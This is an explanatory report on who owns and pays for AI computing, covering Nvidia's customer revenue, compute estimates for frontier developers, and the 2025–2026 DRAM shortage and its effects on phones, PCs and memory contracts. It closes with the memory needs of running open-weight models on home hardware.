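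A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With h at one half, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of the revenue becomes about 22% of the chips.

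Epoch AI used electricity capacity to estimate how many chips CoreWeave has. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips), and it reported 850 megawatts of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided the capacity added in each period by the power that each type of chip needs, then added the chips that did not yet have a building, for a total of about 852,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, it calculated that the working chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rents. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

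The five hyperscalers own about 60% of all the AI computing power Nvidia has supplied. CoreWeave, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the official Chinese customers own part of the rest, which leaves roughly a quarter for "other" owners. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold most of that quarter. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls sovereign AI, meaning projects to build up a country's own computing. Governments champion these projects, but companies usually own the chips, so the category overlaps with the neoclouds. The car maker Tesla reported computing power equivalent to 120,000 H100 chips.

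Smuggling could change the Chinese figure a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in mainland China obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Its central estimate of China's official Nvidia purchases since 2022 is only 400,000. Timing is another source of error, because Nvidia books a sale when a server maker takes delivery, which can be months before the chips run in a data centre.

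### Nvidia's customers in 2026

Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, so Nvidia's accounts are the best guide to what changed in 2026. Nvidia now divides its data-centre revenue into "hyperscale" and everyone else, and has recalculated earlier quarters to match. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives the latest quarter. The amounts below are in billions of dollars:

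| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | Other data-centre customers | Edge Computing | Hyperscale share of data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 48% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 5.8 | 68% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 6.4 | 57% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 7.2 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 8.2 | 56% |

Sales to other data-centre customers doubled between the January and July quarters of 2026, while hyperscale sales grew by 15%. The hyperscalers' share of the world's chips may therefore have stopped rising. Google's TPUs would raise that share, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, so Google may not own all of those.

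The hyperscale column covers more than the five companies in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia defines it as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the top five customers brought in a little over 50% of data-centre revenue, but the new category accounts for 68%. Combining the older disclosures with the new series would therefore create a false jump.

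Kress has used the new categories to answer fears of an AI bubble. In August, Kress predicted that customers outside the hyperscale group would make up roughly half of the data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). They accounted for 45% of it in the quarter just reported and 44% in the next.

The number of customers can overstate the number of separate sources of demand, because the neoclouds in the second column rent chips to some of the companies in the first. CoreWeave earned 45% of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer and 20% from another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies them as almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta has signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave and a $3 billion one with Nebius, another neocloud. Nvidia told regulators that one "AI research and deployment company", very probably OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's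 revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers.

Individual buyers are now a small part of Nvidia's business. In the year ending January 2026, the last full year in which Nvidia reported gaming separately, gaming brought in $16.0 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue, or 7.4%, while data centres brought in 90% (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, 2026). Nvidia now reports gaming as part of Edge Computing, which Our World in Data (2026) found to equal all of Nvidia's former categories outside the data centre combined. Edge Computing includes workstations, robots and cars as well as home computers and games consoles.

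Gaming brought in at most 7.1% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026, because that was the share from Edge Computing, the category that includes it. If gaming still makes up 72% of the category, as it did a year earlier, its share is about 5%. That share is shrinking even though Edge Computing revenue rose by 42% in a year, because the company's total revenue is growing faster.

### The five largest AI developers

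Epoch AI also estimated how much computing five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, including what they rented. The amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
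| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the division's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of its data centres |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million chips, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

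The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison. The memo's figure is 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may exist because Anthropic pays less for each chip, since it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own designs, or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, so a total near a million is believable.

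Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind's models used 1.6 million H100-equivalents. It started with Google's 5 million and assumed that 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The estimate for Meta also relies largely on guesswork.

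The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were working worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. The five developers would then have used 38% of the total. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were working, but the estimates for Google and Meta also fall, so the five developers' share would still be slightly less than half.

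### Computing outside the frontier developers

The other 10 million or so H100-equivalents are harder to trace. Meta used perhaps half of its computing, or 0.8 million H100-equivalents, for recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements. These systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business instead of generative AI. Google used about 1.8 million for purposes other than DeepMind's models, including its own advertising, search and maps, and renting chips to other companies, including Anthropic.

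Chinese owners had about a million, and Tesla's 120,000 were used mostly to train self-driving software. Together with Google's and Meta's other uses, these account for less than 4 million. The remaining 6 million, more than a third of the world's working total, belonged mainly to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the neoclouds. Nobody has published a full breakdown of how their customers used it. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to its own customers may have accounted for up to about 400,000.

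Epoch AI's likely candidates for the rest are smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone may download), and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. This is a serious gap in our knowledge of what drives demand, because the unidentified users could be thousands of ordinary businesses with paying customers or a few hundred start-ups that depend on investors' money.

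### Research, users and revenue

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about equally between inference and research, which includes training new models. Research had the larger share in 2024. The half used for inference, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, serves around one billion people, or more than a thousand users per H100-equivalent. Anthropic spent more than half of its computing money on research and training in 2025.

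A developer is the end user of its own research computing, since no customer has asked for any particular experiment. If all five frontier developers split their computing as OpenAI did, their research used about 3 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the world's working total. Smaller developers' research would add to that, but most AI computing in 2025 probably still served users outside the developers' own laboratories.

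OpenAI and Anthropic each earned more revenue in 2025 than they spent on inference, the computing used to serve their users. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference, including inference for free users, and took in $13 billion from subscribers and businesses, or only about $13 for each of its billion users. Anthropic earned $4.5 billion and spent less than $3.4 billion on inference. Research pushed both companies' total computing spending above their revenue, to $16.3 billion at OpenAI and $6.8 billion at Anthropic.

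Roughly a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from running its models came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to programmers and businesses. Business demand then grew very quickly, especially for coding and for agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May.

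Anthropic's computing bill was growing about fourfold a year (You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Even the third-quarter rate of nearly $40 billion a year is lower than the revenue Anthropic was on course for in May. Its customers could therefore have been paying for all of its computing by then, including research, though not necessarily for its staff and other costs. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and expected to need investors' money for years.

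### Whether institutions only pass on demand

Everyone agrees that institutions place the orders, but they disagree about how demand would change if those institutions had different plans. One view is that institutions drive demand, because they decide how much to buy and find the money before customers have paid for the results. The other is that they pass on the demand of a great many people and firms, so if Microsoft or OpenAI had been more cautious, another company would have bought similar numbers of chips to serve the same users.

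The earliest orders suggest that institutions drove demand, because they came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. CoreWeave ordered $100 million of H100s that summer, and in October Nvidia announced that Oracle would add tens of thousands of its chips. Much larger orders followed once ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and it sold over a million GPUs that year. These larger orders came after AI products had attracted users, but well before most of the revenue from those products.

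Scarcity favours the second reading. Rents rose in early 2026, when they should have fallen if companies had built far more than anyone wanted, as the fibre builders did in the 1990s. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Supply was growing quickly too. The capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's latest index, which takes memory and the links between chips into account.

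High rents alone don't show that customers are driving demand, because developers that want more chips for research also bid up the price. SpaceXAI's first large data centre is stronger evidence. SpaceXAI bought about 300,000 H100-equivalents for the site to carry out its own plans, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site and part of a second one to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's sales were growing fast and it valued the chips more than SpaceXAI did, so chips that SpaceXAI had bought before its own customers needed them were used to serve another company's customers.

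The funding for these purchases also suggests that institutions drive demand. By May 2026, the hyperscalers leading the expansion were putting most of their operating profits into capital spending. Those profits come largely from older businesses such as advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so people who click on an advertisement help to pay for AI chips even if they never use a chatbot. Unless profits grow as fast as capital spending, the companies will soon have to borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, and lenders and shareholders will have to believe that new revenue will come.

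In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) put American business spending on computers, telecommunications equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double the usual level. Business investment in software had not sped up. This might suggest that ordinary firms are not driving the boom, but they may be paying for AI by subscription or by the token, which accountants can treat as a running cost rather than as investment.

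Investors have so far been willing to fund AI computing. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Nvidia is also making large commitments. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The cost of Nvidia's products was about $29 billion in the quarter to October, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow and would use up that supply sooner, but it is still relying on customers' orders years ahead.

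On balance, institutions buy computing for most inference and for recommendation systems to meet other people's demand, and revenue from these uses exceeds the cost of the computing. But developers themselves chose how much frontier research to do, and in 2025 investors covered the part of the cost that customers did not. Institutions also decided how early to build, and a more cautious group of companies might have reached 2026 capacity some years later.

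A real test would be a sharp fall in customers' spending or investors' confidence, and neither has happened since 2022. OpenAI's figures for 2025 suggest that if it had lost its investors, it could have kept answering users' questions but would have had to give up most of its research. After paying for inference, it would have had about $5 billion of revenue left for everything else, and it spent $19 billion on research and development that year.

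## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, cloud companies, phone makers and PC makers together wanted more memory than factories could produce. Over the next year, the average price of DRAM roughly quadrupled. Cloud companies still ordered more memory, while phone makers sold fewer phones. The shortage is the most direct test so far of what happens when institutions and individuals compete for the same supply.

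### How AI orders raised the price of ordinary memory

HBM takes more factory capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM. Its chips are stacked and must be larger to fit the connections that run through them, and one faulty chip can spoil the whole stack. Suppose, for illustration, that HBM takes three times as much capacity per bit, and a factory that could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM moves 30% of its capacity to HBM. It then makes 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM, so its total output falls by a fifth even though it uses the same capacity. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) names this effect as one reason the shortage was unlike earlier ones.

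Memory makers could not replace the lost output quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint expects the main new factories to open only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Companies can get more bits from their existing factories, and SemiMedia reports that Counterpoint expected DRAM output to grow by about 24% in 2026.

That growth did not necessarily help people buying phones. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* reports a forecast that data centres would take up to 70% of the year's output. If we assume, for illustration, that they took half in 2025 and that output grew by 24% in 2026, a 70% share would leave everyone else with about 26% less memory than the year before.

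Data centres also began to need much more ordinary DRAM, because AI agents do a lot of their work on CPUs, which use ordinary memory. According to Counterpoint, AI data centres used to have four GPUs for each CPU but now have two, and the ratio is moving towards one to one. Although AI caused the shortage, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from other types of DRAM grew faster. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory of PCs and servers, rose by 500% and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power version in phones, rose by nearly 400%.

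By the end of 2025, ordinary DRAM was already more profitable than HBM, as GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* reports. In the example above, a maker that charged the same price per bit for both would earn only a third as much from capacity used for HBM. AI companies therefore have to pay more for HBM to keep makers from moving capacity back to ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint saw the price of HBM4, the newest generation, heading towards $4 per gigabit in October 2026, about twice the average DRAM price.

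In November 2025, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2025) observed that cloud companies were relatively flexible about price, so other customers had to raise their own offers to secure supply. Yole Group's *DRAM Market Monitor* explains that AI companies and hyperscalers don't want to fall behind in AI. Phone makers have less room to pay more because their customers can keep their old phones for another year.

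### How much prices rose

TrendForce's revenue figures show how fast the market grew. The first, third and last figures in the table appear in The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*, Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) and 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). The other two figures follow from the reported growth rates.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue, billions of dollars | Growth on the previous quarter |
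|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 41.4 | 31% |
| Fourth, 2025 | About 54 | 29% |
| First, 2026 | 97 | 81% |
| Second, 2026 | About 155 | About 60% |
| Third, 2026 | 192.6 | 24.5% |

Counterpoint's separate estimate of revenue for the last quarter is close. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports it as just under $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier, with shipments up only about 4%. Dividing the 4.69-fold rise in revenue by the 1.04-fold rise in shipments gives an average price about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

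This probably overstates the rise a little. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) gives the 4% as growth since the previous quarter, whereas the revenue change is over a year. If shipments grew over the year by the 24% that Counterpoint expected for output, the price rose to about 3.8 times its earlier level. The true figure is probably between 3.8 and 4.5.

*Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue from flash memory, which keeps files stored when a device is off, rose by around 400% over twelve months. Shipments rose by 14% over the same period, which implies that the price rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level.

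Some buyers faced steeper price rises than the average. The contract price of one common DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Shop prices rose by similar proportions. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that 32 GB DDR5 kits cost 363% more on average than in September 2025, and 32 GB kits of the older DDR4 cost 294% more. A 64 GB kit that had cost $240 was selling for $1,300 to $1,400.

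Older kinds of DRAM also became scarce as the three largest makers moved to more advanced production. Smaller Taiwanese companies supplied these older chips instead. One of them, Nanya, increased its revenue by 59.9% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

### Phones, PCs and games consoles

Phone and PC shipments each fell by about 20% in the third quarter of 2026. For the full year, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts the steepest fall in smartphone shipments on record. It also forecasts an average phone price of $581, 27.6% more than in 2025, so the market would still grow by 6.3% in dollars.

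The shortage hurt buyers of cheap phones the most. Companies shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and shipments in that price range fell by almost 60% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. IDC expects Android phone shipments to fall by 24.3% in 2026 but iPhone shipments by only 1.3%. The same increase in memory costs is a larger share of a cheap phone's price. If the memory in a phone used to cost $10 and now costs $40, the extra $30 is 30% of the price of a $100 phone and 3% of the price of a $1,000 one. The expensive phone may well contain twice as much memory, but the increase would still be only 6%.

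Manufacturers reacted by raising prices, dropping cheap models or putting less memory in each device. Microsoft raised the price of Xbox consoles by $100 to $150 from August 2026. It explained that its storage and memory costs had risen to more than 2.5 times their old level and it expected them to double again by autumn 2027.

Samsung sells more DRAM than any other company, but it also needs DRAM for its phones. It made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, while its phone division lost money.

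TechRadar reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained on a podcast that home and office machines were holding too much of the scarce supply of memory, which he called "quite terrible". After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context. Cloud companies had already offered more for the memory than other buyers, so nobody had to decide whether it would do more good in a data centre.

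### Forecasts that kept moving in the same direction

IDC, a market research firm that tracks device sales, revised its forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments downwards four times:

| Date of forecast | Change in shipments in 2026 | Average price of a phone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | +1.2% | |
| 2 December 2025 | −0.9% | $465 |
| 26 February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 |
| 26 May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 |
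| 26 August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 |

The December and August forecasts differ by about 200 million phones. Factors other than memory contributed to the difference. *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025) attributes part of the first cut to Apple's decision to move the launch of its next basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) also lists the war between the United States and Iran as a cause.

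The biggest miss came between December and February. On 18 December, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) warned that the shortage had become more acute since its last forecasts but did not change the official forecasts. It also offered two gloomier scenarios, the worse of which allowed for a fall in the high single digits. Ten weeks later, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) reported that the outlook was worse than either scenario.

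IDC also pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. In February, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) predicted that memory prices would stabilise by mid-2027. By August, IDC expected them to keep rising until at least 2028.

If a forecaster's revisions were equally likely to go up or down, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight. IDC's record alone could therefore be bad luck. But forecasters of memory prices and sales made the same kind of error:

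| What they were forecasting | First forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in ordinary DRAM contract prices, fourth quarter of 2025 (TrendForce) | 8–13% | 18–23%, then 45–50% |
| Rise in DRAM prices, third quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint) | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| All memory sales in 2026 | More than $400 billion (Counterpoint, December 2025) | $706 billion (TechInsights, April 2026) |

I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* reports TrendForce's first revision, and Counterpoint Research's *Tight Supply, Rising Prices* (2026) attributes Counterpoint's own revision to customers placing orders early. The sales forecasts come from different firms but start from similar figures for 2025 sales. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) put 2025 sales at $200 billion, and the 248% growth in TechInsights' *McClean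 Report April 2026* (2026) implies about $203 billion. Counterpoint expected the market to double, and four months later TechInsights expected it to reach about three and a half times its 2025 size.

Even the April forecast of $706 billion is probably too low. By TrendForce's figures, DRAM alone brought in about $445 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter only matches the third, DRAM will reach about $637 billion for the year. That would leave less than $70 billion of the forecast for flash and everything else, but flash revenue was running at five times its 2025 level by the third quarter.

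Forecasters saw a shortage coming. TechInsights' *Beyond the Supercycle* (October 2025) predicted a "Memory Hypercycle" that would surpass every earlier boom. But in the first quarter of 2026, DRAM prices rose above the level TechInsights had modelled as an absolute ceiling.

Prices are hard to forecast in a shortage because a small error about quantity becomes a large error about price. Economists describe buyers' sensitivity by elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If elasticity is a constant e and supply falls short by a fraction s of what people would buy at the old price, the price must rise to

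(1 − s)^(−1/e)

times its old level before demand matches supply. The elasticities below are illustrative, not measured:

| Shortfall in supply | Price if e = 0.5 | Price if e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 15% | 1.4 times | 5.1 times |

When buyers are fairly sensitive to price, a forecaster who expects a 10% shortfall makes only a small error about price if the shortfall is actually 15%. When buyers are insensitive, the same mistake means predicting that prices will triple when they actually quintuple. As cloud companies buy a larger share of memory, the market becomes less sensitive to price, so forecasters who rely on past shortages will tend to underestimate how high prices can go.

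### Price and production cost

Prices can rise this much even while memory becomes cheaper to make. Production cost sets a rough minimum price, since companies eventually stop making chips that lose money. In a shortage, the price instead depends on how much the last buyer to get any memory is willing to pay. Suppose factories can make 100 chips at $3 each. Cloud companies want 70 and would pay up to $50 each, while phone makers want 60 and would pay up to $12. At $3, the two groups want 130 chips, so the price rises to about $12, where some phone makers give up. If better production methods cut the cost to $2.50, the price stays at $12 and the chipmaker keeps the extra 50 cents per chip. If the cloud companies decide they need all 100 chips, the price goes above $12 and the phone makers get none.

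Memory makers' profits fit this account. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that Nanya's operating margin rose from 6% to 39.1% in the last quarter of 2025. At a 6% margin, $1 of sales costs 94 cents to produce, and at 39.1% it costs about 61 cents. If Nanya's cost per chip did not change, a 54% price rise would explain the increase. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three largest makers will generate roughly $300 billion of free cash from DRAM in 2026, about 65% more than in the whole previous decade.

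Learning curves describe cost, but researchers often fit them to prices because companies keep their costs secret. This does little harm in normal years, but in 2026 it would wrongly suggest that memory had become much more expensive to make. At the long-run decline of 36% a year, the price of a bit should have fallen to 0.64 of its 2025 level by 2026. Instead, it rose to around four times its 2025 level, which is six or seven times what the trend predicted. If the price resumed its old rate of decline, it would take three years or slightly more to return to its 2025 level.

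High memory prices also reduce what cloud companies get for their money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecasts 68% for 2027. It expects their total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If 2025 spending is set at 100, the total would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would take 93 of that in 2026 and 202 in 2027, so spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95.

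On that forecast, cloud companies would raise their budgets by half in 2027 and still spend about 9% less on processors, buildings and power equipment. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's expectation of further growth, unless much of that growth comes from higher prices for the memory in Nvidia's products. The 2027 figure is uncertain, but a forecaster who converts capital spending into computing at 2025 prices would overestimate the amount of computing bought, even if memory's share turns out much smaller than forecast.

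### Contracts that last three to five years

DRAM buyers used to negotiate prices every quarter. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that the largest buyers signed three- to five-year agreements in 2026, and that memory makers are committing up to 70% of their capacity to these agreements.

The 70% figure partly reflects companies' plans. Burke and colleagues collected what the companies told investors in the summer of 2026. Samsung intended to put 60% to 70% of its capacity under long-term contracts, and had agreed terms with its five largest data-centre customers. SanDisk had allocated half of its flash output for 2027 and two-thirds for 2028. Micron's sixteen agreements covered only 20% of its DRAM and a third of its flash, though it expected such deals to eventually bring in about half of its revenue.

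These contracts often limit how much the price can rise. TrendForce estimated in December 2026 that such limits applied to nearly half of all DRAM purchases. It expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, more slowly than before, partly because of the limits and partly because phone and PC makers could hardly pay more. 第一财经 reports that North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory after finishing their contract negotiations, and that these orders were the main reason prices rose in the third quarter.

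Fixed volumes also make the rest of the market more volatile. If contracts cover 70% of planned output and supply turns out 10% smaller than planned, buyers without contracts lose a third of their memory, because the whole shortfall comes out of the remaining 30%. Any surplus also ends up in that part of the market. Smaller companies and people building their own PCs mostly buy there, so their prices could become less stable even if the average price became steadier.

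### Whether the cycle of shortage and glut has ended

Memory makers have long swung between shortages and gluts, as they did in the 1980s and 1990s. Samsung told investors that changing demand for consumer products caused those swings, and that a larger share of long-term orders should make its business more stable. IDC has called the move of capacity to AI data centres a "permanent reallocation". TechInsights reports a growing expectation that profit margins will settle above the average of earlier cycles. Avril Wu of TrendForce, who has followed memory for almost 20 years, said that "this time really is different". Burke and colleagues think the makers may succeed in ending the cycle, but that this would be bad for consumers, who would lose the periods of cheap memory that used to follow each shortage.

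Few people in the industry expect prices to fall soon. Peter Shu, chairman of the memory-module maker Transcend, expects prices to level off and sees little chance of a decline. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise faster again in early 2027.

One reason to expect the cycle to continue is that companies have built too many factories after a few very profitable years in the past, and they have never had as much money to build with as in 2026. Several of the new factories are due at about the same time, in 2028. Chinese makers have further reason to expand because they want customers and their government wants a domestic industry. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose by six percentage points in a year to 10%, then fell to 9% in the third quarter. YMTC shipped 16% of the world's flash bits in that quarter, nearly four percentage points more than a year earlier.

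Samsung's explanation of past cycles also leaves out overbuilding. The gluts came from too many factories as well as weak consumer demand, and a contract with a cloud company doesn't stop a rival from building more. Ten cloud and AI companies aren't necessarily safer customers than hundreds of millions of phone buyers, either. Phone buyers rarely all change their minds in the same quarter, but the largest AI buyers are spending on the same expectation and could cut back together if it proved wrong. A customer in trouble may also ask to renegotiate its contract, and a supplier that hopes to keep that customer may agree.

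The argument for a lasting change is therefore stronger for the next two years than for the next ten. Until 2028, supply can grow only slowly, and contracts protect a large part of the memory makers' income. Three- to five-year contracts signed in 2026 will expire between 2029 and 2031, after the new factories have opened, and cloud companies will then be negotiating with suppliers that have far more memory to sell.

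## Open-weight models and computing at home

Anyone can download open-weight models. If these models can do most people's work and run on affordable computers, individuals will have a strong reason to buy better machines. Consumer spending could then fund the next advances in chips, as gamers' spending did before 2012. Home computers can already run capable open-weight models, but much of the models' use is on rented data-centre chips, and there is little sign so far that individuals are buying much hardware for AI.

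### How much memory a model needs

A language model's parameters are the numbers that its developer adjusted during training. A chip has to read them from memory as it produces each token, so to run at a reasonable speed they should all fit in the memory attached to the chip:

memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, makes the model somewhat worse but shrinks it to 16 GB, so it fits on the card.

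The real margin is smaller. Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes for each parameter of a typical 4-bit model. It also adds memory for other software and for the KV cache, a running record of the text the model has read and written so far. The table gives the totals for a 32-billion-parameter model in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory.

| | With 8,000 tokens of text | With 20,000 tokens of text |
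|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 4 bits | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| KV cache | 6.6 | 15 |
| Other software | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24.7 | 33.1 |

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per response. At that length, the largest model that fits on the card shrinks from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. A model that fits when responses are shorter may therefore run out of memory partway through a hard problem, unless the software compresses the cache.

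The best open-weight models are far larger than this. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). This design saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need a different 40 billion. At 4 bits the whole model takes up about 400 GB, the memory of thirteen RTX 5090s. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It would need about fifty of these cards, which would have cost around $125,000 in 2025.

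### How far home machines lag behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The models that fit on one card matched the performance that the best models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
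| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

On GPQA-Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% in July 2025. The original GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, had scored 31% in 2023. Small models improved so quickly partly because developers train them on the output of large ones, a method called distillation.

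The figures probably understate how far home models lag. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LMArena, the only one of the four measures based on people's preferences, showed the longest lag, which is consistent with this. The other three are not independent of one another, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI also assumed only 8,000 tokens of text, which favours home models because longer text needs more of the card's memory.

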